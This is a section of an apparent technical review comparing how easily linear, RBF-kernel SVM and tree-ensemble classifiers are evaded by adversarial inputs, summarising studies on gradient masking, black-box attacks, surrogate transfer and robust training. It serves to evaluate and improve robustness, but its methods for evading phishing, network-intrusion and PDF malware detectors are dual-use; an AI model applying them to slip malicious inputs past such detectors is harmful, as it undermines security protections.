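| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 96.7% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% | 82.5% | 79.7% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 0.3% | 11.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

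The attack's success rate fell steeply over a small range of γ, while the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. The same happened with the USPS digits, where the share of 6s that passed as 7s dropped from 92.9% at γ = 0.01 to 8.2% at γ = 0.06. The decline was slower for spam, from 41.8% at γ = 0.2 to 13.3% at γ = 100. Descent always succeeded against linear SVMs on MNIST.

The columns on close support vectors show a measure that Han and Rubinstein propose for predicting vulnerability before an attack. They count how many support vectors of one class have a support vector of the other class within a distance of 2/√γ. At that distance the kernel has fallen to exp(−4), or about 0.02. If few support vectors are this close to one of the other class, the decision function is nearly flat in the gap between the classes, and descent gets trapped there.

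The prediction is only rough. For USPS 1s at γ = 0.06, the share of close support vectors was 98.3%, but only 8% of the attacks succeeded. For MNIST 5s at γ = 0.1, the share was 0.2%, and 41.8% of the attacks succeeded.

Narrow kernels could have this effect by moving the boundary away or by hiding the gradient. The one-feature detector shows that a narrow kernel can hide the gradient without moving the boundary away. Both coefficients are still 1, b is still 0.1, and the attack again starts from x = −0.5. With γ = 0.1, the slope there is −0.17, and descent moves right until it crosses the boundary at 1.28. With γ = 1, the boundary is closer, at 1.07, but descent moves left and fails, so this attack makes the detector with the nearer boundary look safer.

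The direction changes where the pulls of the two support vectors cancel. If they have equal coefficients and lie on the same side of the file, at distances d₁ and d₂, this happens at

γ = ln(d₂/d₁) / (d₂² − d₁²).

Here the distances are 0.5 and 2.5, so the turning point is γ = 0.27. Han and Rubinstein use the general formula, with unequal coefficients, to explain the sudden drop in success.

Han and Rubinstein's experiments with all ten digits indicate that the gradient was hidden on real data too. A multiclass SVM computes one score per digit and picks the highest. Descending the gradient of the highest score, f₁, can also lower the runner-up, f₂, so that their order never changes. They therefore made the attack descend the gradient of f₁/f₂. If both scores are positive, the search direction then depends on their proportional changes, so even a small f₂ can guide the search.

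On an MNIST model with γ = 0.5, ordinary descent succeeded on 24.4% of the images and the quotient attack on all of them. The average total change was 17.7 for the successful descents and 17.8 for the quotient attack, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. So the three quarters of images on which descent failed also had evasions nearby. The quotient attack also succeeded every time for γ from 0.01 to 10.

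Using the quotient of the two highest scores raised success on the USPS digits only from 38.2% to 71.2%, because the second-highest score was always negative there. With two classes, the scores are each other's negatives, so the quotient is always −1 and has no gradient. The results for 3s and 4s therefore lack this check. Han and Rubinstein are right that a narrower kernel can protect against gradient descent, but their multiclass results suggest that it doesn't protect against evasion in general. Gaussian kernels also don't always mask gradients. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found no sign of masking in the Gaussian-kernel SVMs they checked.

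### Estimated gradients and random search on trees

An attacker can try to get round the missing gradient of a tree ensemble by estimating it from the model's outputs. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared three attacks on random forests and on XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting:

- ZOO changes one feature at a time by a small amount δ and divides the resulting change in the loss by δ. It then moves the features according to the signs of these estimates.
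- Square Attack changes random groups of features and keeps a change if it raises the loss.
- HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels. It finds a point on the boundary by repeated halving and probes at random around it to estimate which way the boundary faces.

They used one dataset of phishing web addresses and three of network traffic. After scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1, they allowed L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 and averaged the accuracy over ten budgets from 0 to 0.3:

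| Dataset (features) | Model | No attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
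| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

XGBoost looks more robust than the forest on all four datasets under ZOO but is less robust on three of them under Square Attack, so the choice of attack matters more here than the choice of model.

ZOO fails because a small change usually leaves the file in the same box. The loss then does not change, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero and has no direction to follow. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute ZOO's partial success on forests to the smoother boundaries that result from averaging many trees. A forest's score is still constant inside each box, so "smoother" can only mean that the score changes in more and smaller steps. Their forests on the phishing data did have deeper trees than XGBoost, with up to 12 levels compared with 6, and a small change is more likely to cross a threshold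 when there are more of them. Square Attack does not need a slope, and it moves many features far enough to cross thresholds.

More computation did not make ZOO a strong attack. On the phishing data, Rajhans and Khawarev varied the share of features it probed from 12% to 100%, and XGBoost's average accuracy stayed at 0.970. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 left it at 0.920. The forest's accuracy fell from 0.957 to 0.926 in the first test and from 0.843 to 0.820 in the second. On UNSW-NB15, probing more features lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack. Both tests varied how often ZOO probed, but not how far. A longer probe could cross a threshold and register a change, so the result applies mainly to versions of the attack that use small probes.

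Rajhans and Khawarev also retrained the models on their original data plus altered copies generated with Square Attack, equal in number to 25% of the training set. For XGBoost on the phishing data, average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.001. Accuracy under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so someone who tested only with ZOO would have concluded that retraining had weakened the model.

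The forest on UNSW-NB15 improved from 0.184 to 0.340 under Square Attack, but the forest on the phishing data got slightly worse, from 0.769 to 0.720. Better results against the attack used in training could mean only that the model has learned to resist that search. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 improved under all three attacks, by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump.

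The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost is reproducible. Over five random seeds, it averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. Unequal query counts do not explain the gap, because on the phishing data ZOO made 980 queries per file and budget and Square Attack only 150. HopSkipJump is harder to judge because Rajhans and Khawarev gave it few queries and tested it on 120 files instead of 300, which may explain its weak results on the datasets with many features. They also warn that features that give away the label could explain the nearly perfect accuracy on two of the datasets.

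The most important caveat is that none of the attacks had to produce valid inputs. In network traffic, for example, the number of packets limits the number of bytes. Similarly, Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as taking two or three values. The two values of a binary feature are always at least two standard deviations apart, so a change of 0.3 cannot turn one into the other. Successful attacks on such features push a value across a nearby threshold, but no real web address has the altered features. XGBoost's boundary is therefore near the data in feature space, but the 0.362 figure does not measure how often a real phisher would succeed.

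### Gradients from another model

An attacker who gets no useful gradient from the target can take one from a surrogate. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target. This attacker succeeded only slightly less often than one who knew the classifier. But the surrogate was the same type of classifier as the target, so it may well have been flat in the same places. A surrogate from another family is a better check for masking.

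Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested how well evasions transfer between families of classifier. They trained a deep network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, altered test digits to fool one of them, and ran the others on the altered digits. Of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, the linear SVM misclassified 91.4% and the tree 87.4%. Gradient descent cannot start on a tree, but the gradient of a linear model was enough to fool this one on most digits. The tree was the most vulnerable target overall, with error rates between 47% and 89% depending on which classifier the digits were altered to fool.

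This result is possible even if the tree and the linear model have different boundaries. The attack on logistic regression changed pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which can cross many thresholds whichever model supplied the direction. The reverse comparison is also unreliable. Papernot and colleagues could not adjust the size of their attack on the tree, and its changes were less than a tenth as large as the others, which could explain the weak transfer from the tree.

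Unlike that study, Han and Rubinstein's included an RBF kernel. When they used one RBF-kernel SVM as the surrogate for another trained on different images, the quotient attack fooled the target in 65% to 72% of cases. It fooled an RBF network in 61% to 69%.

Attackers who lack training data like the target's can generate some by querying the target. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 digits, queried the target for their labels and trained a surrogate. They then added a copy of each digit, shifted along the signs of the surrogate's gradient, queried the target for the new labels and trained again. Each round doubles the data, so three rounds take 800 queries in total. With a logistic-regression surrogate built this way, they made a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.2% of altered digits and one hosted by Google 88.9%. Amazon's classifier turned out to be logistic regression too,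 which made it easy to attack, while Google had not disclosed its method.

Trees were the hardest to imitate. In a query-saving version of the procedure, a deep surrogate agreed with the tree on 49% of test digits and with the other targets on 77% to 83%. The high rates of transfer to the tree came from models that shared its training data, so an attacker who must rely on queries may do worse.

Newer work has also found that evasions cross between families. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) altered small colour photographs to fool a deep network, then passed them to older classifiers that work on histograms of edge directions, including a decision tree, a linear SVM and an RBF-kernel SVM. Across all the older classifiers, accuracy fell by between 17% and 59% of its original value. But the three named here were poor classifiers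 to begin with, correct on only 23% to 41% of photographs in cross-validation. A single gradient step did more damage to the older classifiers than ten smaller ones, perhaps because the longer search fitted the deep network too closely.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports a case in which a neural surrogate worked better against XGBoost than other tree models did. Evasions made on TabICL, a pre-trained network for tabular data, cut XGBoost's accuracy to 56.7% on one dataset. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), logistic regression and XGBoost were about equally good surrogates against classifiers built on language models, with average success rates of 50.5% and 50.1%. An attacker therefore doesn't need a surrogate from the target's own model family, and a simple linear one is a reasonable first choice.

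### Matching the attack to the classifier

For a linear classifier, the distance formula gives the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary. If features have caps or can only increase, changing them in order of how much each unit lowers the score, largest first, gives the exact minimum under L1. Any attack that returns a larger minimal perturbation has failed.

For an RBF-kernel SVM, no single attack is reliable. A tester should run descent with and without the mimicry term, add evasions from surrogates of other families, and keep the smallest successful change for each file. Where features can change freely, a tester can also search without a gradient. The straight line from a malicious file to any accepted legitimate one must cross the boundary, and repeatedly halving the line finds a crossing. In the one-feature example, this search leads from −0.5 to the evasion at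 1.07 that descent missed. Any evasion found by these methods gives an upper limit on the minimal perturbation, while a guaranteed radius, such as the one from the kernel-space norm, gives a lower limit.

ZOO's failure on XGBoost is not evidence that the model is robust. For tree ensembles, mixed-integer search gives the exact distance to the boundary if the solver finishes. For larger ensembles, Square Attack and attacks on surrogate models can find evasions, and approximate verification can rule them out. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend Square Attack as the main test and HopSkipJump as a supplement.

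Even a suitable attack can fail because of its settings. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small neural network on UNSW-NB15 with a budget of 0.3. Ten gradient steps of 0.01 left an average accuracy of 0.761, whereas a single step of 0.3 lowered it to 0.713. The ten steps could move a feature by at most 0.1, so they could not use the full budget. With steps of 0.05, the attack lowered accuracy to 0.679. A simple safeguard is to check that a supposedly stronger attack does at least as much damage as a weaker one, and that a large enough budget defeats the classifier unless limits on the features make evasion impossible.

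## The three families compared on the same tasks

A fair comparison of linear, RBF-kernel and tree classifiers has to use the same inputs for all three and an attack suited to each. Few studies do both. In the best evidence, ordinarily trained tree ensembles are the easiest of the three to evade. RBF-kernel SVMs usually look hardest, but the attacks used to reach that result can miss evasions close to the original input.

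### Digits under four norms

Kantchelian and colleagues made the broadest comparison in 2016. They trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST and tested them on 1,990 images. Each pixel is a feature, and the attacker can change each one independently, constrained only to values between 0 and 1.

| Model | Settings | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | one weight per pixel | 1.5% | exact |
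| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | one weight per pixel | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Polytope machine | 30 linear scores per class | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | three hidden layers | 0.25% | gradient and coordinate search |
| RBF-kernel SVM | γ = 0.04 | 0.25% | gradient and coordinate search |

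The polytope machine takes the highest of 30 linear scores for each class and compares the two, so its boundary consists of many flat pieces. The five nonlinear models are equally accurate for practical purposes, since 0.20% and 0.25% correspond to four and five mistakes, while the linear models made about 30. Kantchelian and colleagues chose the settings that minimised error on the test images, so all the error rates are somewhat optimistic.

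They then took 100 test images that every model labelled correctly and looked for the smallest perturbation of each that would make a model misclassify it. For the two models with no exact method for finding this perturbation, they used projected gradient descent under L1, L2 and L-infinity. Under L0, they changed one pixel at a time, trying a grid of values for each.

The two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under all four norms. The linear models were harder to evade, although they made at least six times as many errors on unaltered images. The RBF-kernel SVM seemed to be the hardest to evade, and the neural network and the polytope machine were about equally hard. Kantchelian and colleagues call the L1 and L2 changes that defeated the trees negligible. For boosted trees on the same two digits, Chen and colleagues computed a mean L1 distance smaller than the change from turning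 one black pixel white.

The ranking of trees below linear models is secure for this task because the distances for both are exact. It holds only for ordinary training, since robust splitting moves the boundaries of boosted trees much farther from these digits. The SVM's first place is less secure because its distances are upper bounds, and a better search could find shorter ones that lower its rank.

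### What brittle trees imply for the linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness of neural networks to their nearly linear behaviour. Kantchelian and colleagues object that boosted trees are extremely nonlinear and even easier to evade than neural networks.

This result shows that a model can be fragile without being nearly linear, so making a classifier less linear will not necessarily protect it. The result is consistent with the original argument that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples.

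A tree ensemble can also behave much like a linear classifier even though its score is flat almost everywhere. Suppose a malicious input has 100 pixels, each with a value of 0.6, and three detectors each compute a sum over the pixels and subtract 50.5. The first adds up the pixel values, which gives a score of 9.5. The second replaces each pixel's value with ten stumps, whose thresholds lie at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Each stump adds 0.1 if the pixel reaches its threshold, so together they round the pixel to the nearest tenth. The third has a single stump per pixel, which adds 1 if the pixel is at least 0.59.

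| Detector | L1 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| Ten evenly spaced stumps per pixel | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| One stump per pixel, at 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The second detector's evasion distances are within a factor of two of those for the linear detector it imitates, because small changes to many pixels still add up. The third is much easier to evade because its thresholds are right next to the input. If they were at 0.1 instead, the distances would be 25 and 0.5, and it would be the hardest of the three to evade.

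The L1 results suggest that, for real trees, where the thresholds lie matters more than how small changes add up. Goodfellow's argument explains why a tiny change per pixel can be enough when the attacker changes every pixel. L1 measures the total change, so spreading it over many pixels brings no such advantage, yet the trees were the least robust under L1 too.

RBF-kernel SVMs and tree ensembles are both strongly nonlinear, but they ended up at opposite ends of the robustness ranking. Nonlinearity alone is therefore a poor predictor of how robust a classifier is.

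### Linear, polynomial and RBF-kernel SVMs

Fawzi and colleagues proposed instead that classifiers are fragile when they are not flexible enough for the task. To test this, they measured L2 distances for SVMs of increasing flexibility. Besides linear and RBF-kernel SVMs, they trained two with polynomial kernels, whose scores are quadratic or cubic functions of the input. One task was to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with 2,000 training and 1,000 test images, each shifted slightly at random. The other was to tell photographs of aeroplanes from those of cars, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. They scaled every image to a Euclidean length of 1.

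| SVM | Digits: test error | Digits: mean distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, the narrow RBF kernel had the highest accuracy and a measured distance to the boundary four times that of the linear SVM. That distance is large for this task, since the nearest training image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average. When a classifier labels two images differently, its boundary must cross the straight line between them, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the length of that line. If the images formed pairs in which each was the other's nearest image of the opposite digit, a classifier that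 labeled them all correctly could average a distance of at most 0.36.

The gain nearly vanished on the photographs. The average gap between opposite classes there was 0.39, but the best SVM's boundary was only 0.06 away. The quadratic SVM was slightly easier to evade than the linear one, despite its much lower error rate.

These figures are averages over training images, from a subgradient search that guarantees only upper bounds. The bounds may be loosest for the narrow kernel. If the width parameter σ² is the variance of the Gaussian, the narrow kernel (σ² = 0.1) falls to about 0.07 at a distance of 0.72, while the wide kernel (σ² = 1) is still at 0.77. Han and Rubinstein later showed that gradient attacks fail more often when the kernel is narrow, even when evasions exist nearby. The advantage over the linear SVM is plausible on the digits, but its size is uncertain.

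Fawzi and colleagues also derived a ceiling for quadratic classifiers, which depends on how much the average squares and products of the features differ between the classes. It was 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs. They took the higher ceiling as a sign that better training could make quadratic classifiers more robust. But if a classifier labels every training image correctly, moving an image to the nearest one of the other class always changes its label, so the average distance cannot exceed 0.72 for the digits or 0.39 for the photographs. Both quadratic ceilings are above these limits, so they don't constrain such a classifier any further.

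The trees in the 2016 benchmark show that a flexible classifier is not necessarily hard to evade. A forest with trees up to 22 levels deep can fit very complicated boundaries, and this one made only four mistakes in 1,990, but it was among the easiest models to evade. A flexible model can have a distant boundary, but training may not produce one.

Random changes still had to be much larger than deliberate ones when the boundary was curved. On the digits, random noise had to be 12 times as long as the deliberate change for the linear SVM, 11 times for the quadratic one and 10 times for the cubic one. Fawzi and colleagues left RBF-kernel SVMs out of this test because these often assign small pockets of the input space to one class and everything else to the other, and the noise tolerated by the second class can then be infinite. This is the enclosure described earlier, but here it arose without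 anyone designing it.

### Kernel machines against neural networks

Yadav and colleagues published a much larger study comparing kernel classifiers with neural networks in November 2026. It includes no linear models or trees, so it is evidence about how robust RBF-type boundaries are, but not about how they rank among the three families.

Their main tests used three sets of small greyscale images, each with ten classes: clothing (FashionMNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and digits (QMNIST). They trained three types of kernel classifier. All three compute a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, but each minimises a different loss in training. Kernel SVMs use the hinge loss, kernel ridge regression uses the squared error, and kernel logistic regression uses the logistic loss. For each type, they kept the settings that gave the best accuracy on unaltered validation images.

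The study combined each loss with a Gaussian kernel and with a Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖₂/σ). This Laplacian kernel uses Euclidean distance, whereas the one Russu recommends as a defense against sparse attacks uses L1 distance. The study therefore does not test Russu's recommendation, and its attacks on images were all dense.

The attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD) with 100 steps and AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adapts its step size. The table shows accuracy under PGD for L-infinity budgets of 0, 8/255 and 20/255. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet is a much larger one, both with ordinary training.

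| Model | FashionMNIST: 0, 8, 20 | KMNIST: 0, 8, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6%, 50.7%, 8.3% | 93.1%, 83.0%, 49.5% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0%, 69.1%, 34.8% | 90.5%, 82.9%, 60.4% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3%, 66.3%, 30.4% | 92.6%, 86.7%, 69.5% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2%, 73.0%, 48.2% | 92.3%, 85.1%, 62.6% |
| LeNet | 90.5%, 26.9%, 0.2% | 95.5%, 87.3%, 57.6% |
| WideResNet | 93.6%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 98.6%, 95.0%, 30.7% |

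Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are consistently more robust than networks without adversarial training. The difference is very large on FashionMNIST. On KMNIST, however, both networks did better than all four kernel machines at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the Gaussian SVM was still behind LeNet at 20/255. The kernel machines' accuracy starts lower but falls more slowly as the budget grows, so the ranking depends on the budget.

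#### The same kernel with a different loss

On KMNIST, Gaussian kernel logistic regression still labelled 73.4% of the images correctly at a budget of 40/255. At the same budget, LeNet scored 28.0% even after adversarial training, and Gaussian ridge regression scored 12.5%. For the Gaussian SVM, the text gives 16.2%, but the table of results under projected gradient descent gives 3.9%. Both figures are far below that of logistic regression, so the kernel alone does not determine how robust the classifier is.

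The loss may not be the whole explanation, because Yadav and colleagues searched different ranges of kernel widths for the two models and tuned a learning rate for logistic regression but a regularisation penalty for the SVM. The best kernel also depended on the loss, with Laplacian kernels generally doing better with the squared error and Gaussian kernels with the logistic loss.

Kernel logistic regression's robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered images. With a Gaussian kernel, it reached 86.9% on FashionMNIST, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for WideResNet.

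Results for individual images agree with the averages. For images that every model labelled correctly, Yadav and colleagues estimated the minimal perturbation with a binary search over budgets, running the adaptive attack at each one tried. For the median KMNIST image, the perturbation that defeated kernel logistic regression was nearly twice as large as the one that defeated adversarially trained networks. These estimates are again upper bounds.

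#### How far the black-box check goes

To test for gradient masking, Yadav and colleagues also attacked the models with SPSA, which doesn't use the models' gradients. SPSA moves every pixel slightly up or down at random, then makes the opposite change, and estimates the slope from the difference in loss. They averaged 16 such estimates per step, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. If SPSA had done more damage than the gradient attack, the computed gradients would have been misleading.

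The check revealed masked gradients in one family of models, which approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features. On KMNIST at 8/255, one such model kept 84.6% accuracy under the gradient attack but only 30.1% under SPSA. SPSA was weaker than the gradient attack against the ordinary kernel machines, so Yadav and colleagues infer that the gradients of these machines were not masked.

That inference is too strong. SPSA's probes moved each pixel by at most 0.001, so they measured the same local slope as the gradient does. The one-feature detector showed that a correct slope can still lead an attacker away from the only evasion. SPSA was also too weak an attack on these models to reveal anything but severe masking. On FashionMNIST at 20/255, it left the Gaussian SVM with 50.2% accuracy, compared with 8.3% under the gradient attack. For Gaussian logistic regression, the tabulated checks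 cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, the dataset behind the 73.4% figure.

Han and Rubinstein's quotient attack succeeded on digits where ordinary descent had failed, so smooth kernel scores do not guarantee that an attack will find the evasions that exist. Yadav and colleagues consider it unlikely that attacks designed for neural networks overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, because kernel scores should be smooth. Running the quotient attack on the 2026 models, or starting from evasions found on other models, would be a stronger check than SPSA.

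#### Smoothness, width and feature learning

Yadav and colleagues studied kernels from the Matérn family, in which a parameter ν sets how smooth the score is. The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels are the two ends of the range they studied. The Laplacian kernel has ν = 1/2 and a sharp peak at each training point, and the Gaussian kernel is the limit as ν grows. With σ = 1, the Laplacian kernel falls to 0.90 at a distance of 0.1, where the Gaussian kernel is still at 0.995. At a distance of 3, the Laplacian kernel is the larger of the two, at 0.05 compared with 0.01.

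When ν was varied with the width and regularisation fixed, smoother kernels gave lower robust accuracy on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). On FashionMNIST, the results were close and showed no clear pattern.

Narrower Laplacian kernels tended to lower accuracy on unaltered images and raise it under strong attacks. The effect of width varied more between datasets for the Gaussian kernel. Regularisation made little difference until it was very strong, when it improved robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

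All these experiments on kernel settings used projected gradient descent, so they cannot distinguish whether the boundary moved away or the search became harder. Han and Rubinstein's experiment with kernel width has the same ambiguity.

Another variant, the recursive feature machine, learns which directions of the input matter. After each round of training, it stretches the input along the directions in which the score changes fastest, then trains again. On SVHN, this raised the accuracy of a Gaussian kernel machine from 62.6% to 82.5%. At a budget of 2/255, the learned version was still slightly ahead, with 56.6% against 53.9%, but at 8/255 it fell to 21.3%, below the original's 34.4%. This is likely because stretching a direction makes the score change faster along it, which helps an attacker as well as the classifier.

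On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs used earlier for tree classifiers, kernels had a small advantage. They beat fully connected networks by up to four percentage points on four of five randomly chosen pairs of classes. LeNet was about as robust as kernels under L2 attacks and more robust under L-infinity attacks. These results resemble the small differences that Fawzi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and cars.

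#### Robust training for kernel machines

Yadav and colleagues also trained Gaussian kernel logistic regression to resist attack. For two classes and an L-infinity budget of ε, they minimise

Σᵢ lossᵢ + ε Σᵢ ‖∇g(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖g‖²,

where ‖g‖ is the norm of the score in kernel space. The middle term penalises the dual norm of the slope at each training point. For a linear score, the slope is w everywhere, so with n training points this term becomes nε‖w‖₁. That is the same penalty that Xu and colleagues derived for a linear SVM whose adversary has a total budget of nε.

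The slope of a curved score at a training point predicts only the effect of small changes, so the penalty only approximates the worst case and gives no guarantee. The method also needs a kernel that can be differentiated twice, which excludes the Laplacian. On KMNIST, the trained model scored 88.4% without an attack and 82.4% at an attack budget of 20/255, higher than every model in the table above at that budget. Training for ten classes took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression.

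#### Tables instead of images

The study's last experiment used tabular data covering phishing websites, a bank's marketing calls and the Adult census records. The attack, CaFA, first infers rules that valid records obey. It then changes a record so that the model misclassifies it, and uses a logic solver to correct the changed record so that it obeys the rules. The table gives accuracy before the attack and after the solver's correction, at a budget of 0.03.

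| Dataset | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8%, 38.1% | 92.6%, 36.8% | 95.2%, 56.4% |
| Bank marketing | 87.8%, 80.8% | 89.7%, 85.6% | 89.7%, 66.2% |
| Adult | 84.3%, 61.3% | 72.4%, 45.4% | 80.8%, 33.7% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on the first two datasets and less robust on the third. But a different kernel machine does best on each of the first two, and the other one does worse than the network. The accuracy figures after an attack cover only records that satisfy the rules, which need not be the same records for each model. On the bank data, kernel ridge regression scored 89.7% before the attack and 91.9% after the first stage of a stronger attack. An attack cannot make a model more accurate on the same records, so the figures before and after are not directly comparable.

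### Recent comparisons on tabular data

Recent comparisons on tabular data, where trees are a standard choice, include trees but mostly leave out RBF-kernel SVMs. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) attacked logistic regression, single trees, random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and neural models on five public datasets. The attacker sees only predicted labels. The attack ranks features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and changes the most influential ones until the label flips. It then searches for a smaller change that still flips it.

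The attack succeeded on more than 95% of inputs for every model and dataset, and on 100% for three of the datasets. All the models are therefore vulnerable, but these results aren't enough to rank them because the paper doesn't report how large the successful changes were. Even if those sizes were reported, they wouldn't be comparable across models, because the attack weights each feature by its SHAP value for the model under attack. The number of steps doesn't give a consistent ranking either, since a single tree took the fewest steps of all the models on one dataset (3.3 on average) and the most on another (7.5).

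Kazoom and colleagues also quote black-box results from Agarwal and Ratha (2021) on a credit-approval dataset, and these do include an RBF-kernel SVM:

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.4% | 59.5% |
| Linear SVM | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| RBF-kernel SVM | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| Decision tree | 85.0% | 32.4% |

Here the tree looks hardest to evade, the reverse of the 2016 ranking. That result is doubtful because the newer attack succeeded on 95.7% of inputs for a decision tree on the same dataset. The two trees came from different training runs, so the comparison is rough, but a threefold difference in success rate fits what Rajhans and Khawarev found on XGBoost, where a weak attack made a vulnerable model look safe. The success rate against the RBF-kernel SVM falls between the rates against the two linear models, which are 27 points apart, so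 the table does not show whether linear or RBF boundaries are harder to evade.

*A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) lets the attacker move an input only within the region spanned by its K most similar training cases, so the attack budget depends on how closely the data are spaced instead of on a norm. The results are averages over 27 tabular datasets. LightGBM in the table is another gradient-boosting program.

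| Model | No attack | K = 1 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.5% | 74.2% | 68.4% |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| LightGBM | 83.5% | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| XGBoost | 83.4% | 69.1% | 63.3% |

Without an attack, boosted trees were about four points more accurate than logistic regression, but with K = 3 they were at least five points less accurate. This agrees with the 2016 result on digits and extends it to many more tasks. The agreement is only partial evidence, because the study does not compute exact minimal perturbations. It also does not include an RBF-kernel SVM. The nearest-neighbour classifier in the same study lost 36 points with K = 3 but only 4 with K = 1, so the choice of region can greatly change a classifier's ranking.

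Neither study separates sparse attacks, which alter a few fields, from dense attacks, which make small changes to every field. A bank or fraud team therefore can't tell from these studies whether the same ranking of classifiers holds for both.

### Early tests on PDF detectors

Before these comparisons, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) and Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) tried to evade complete PDF detectors of the kind people might deploy. These included one built on a random forest and another on an RBF-kernel SVM. Xu, Qi and Evans used a genetic algorithm to search for malicious PDF files that evade detection. The algorithm produces many variants of a file and keeps altering the most promising ones.

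This kind of search is a more practical test than the digit benchmark because it produces a file instead of a point in feature space, but it is less useful for comparing boundaries. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that a genetic algorithm needs tuning and, unlike their solver, cannot guarantee the smallest change. One detector might also take more attempts to evade than another because the two use different features. Biggio and colleagues avoided this second problem in their 2013 experiment by giving a linear SVM and an RBF-kernel SVM the same features, and they found that evading the linear one took fewer added keywords.

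### Evidence by family and type of attack

The table covers ordinarily trained classifiers unless it states otherwise.

| Family | Attack | Finding | Strength of the attack | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sparse | Harder to evade than trees on digits; easier than an RBF-kernel SVM on PDFs in 2013 | Exact on digits | Comparisons with trees on tabular data under L0 or L1 |
| Linear | Dense | Harder to evade than trees on digits; a quarter of the best RBF distance on one digit task, two thirds on photographs | Exact in Kantchelian and colleagues; subgradient search in Fawzi and colleagues | Linear models in the 2026 kernel study |
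| RBF kernel | Sparse | Seemed hardest to evade on digits | Gradient and coordinate search, which give upper bounds | Exact distances; recent studies of any kind |
| RBF kernel | Dense | Seemed hardest to evade on digits; in 2026, results varied greatly with the training loss | Gradient attacks, with a black-box check that measures only local slopes | Exact distances; a comparison with robustly trained trees |
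| Trees | Sparse | Easiest to evade on digits; adversarial boosting put them ahead of the RBF-kernel SVM under L0 | Exact for ordinary trees, best effort for hardened ones | Comparisons with the other families on tabular data |
| Trees | Dense | Easiest to evade on digits | Exact | Exact comparisons with the other families on tabular data |
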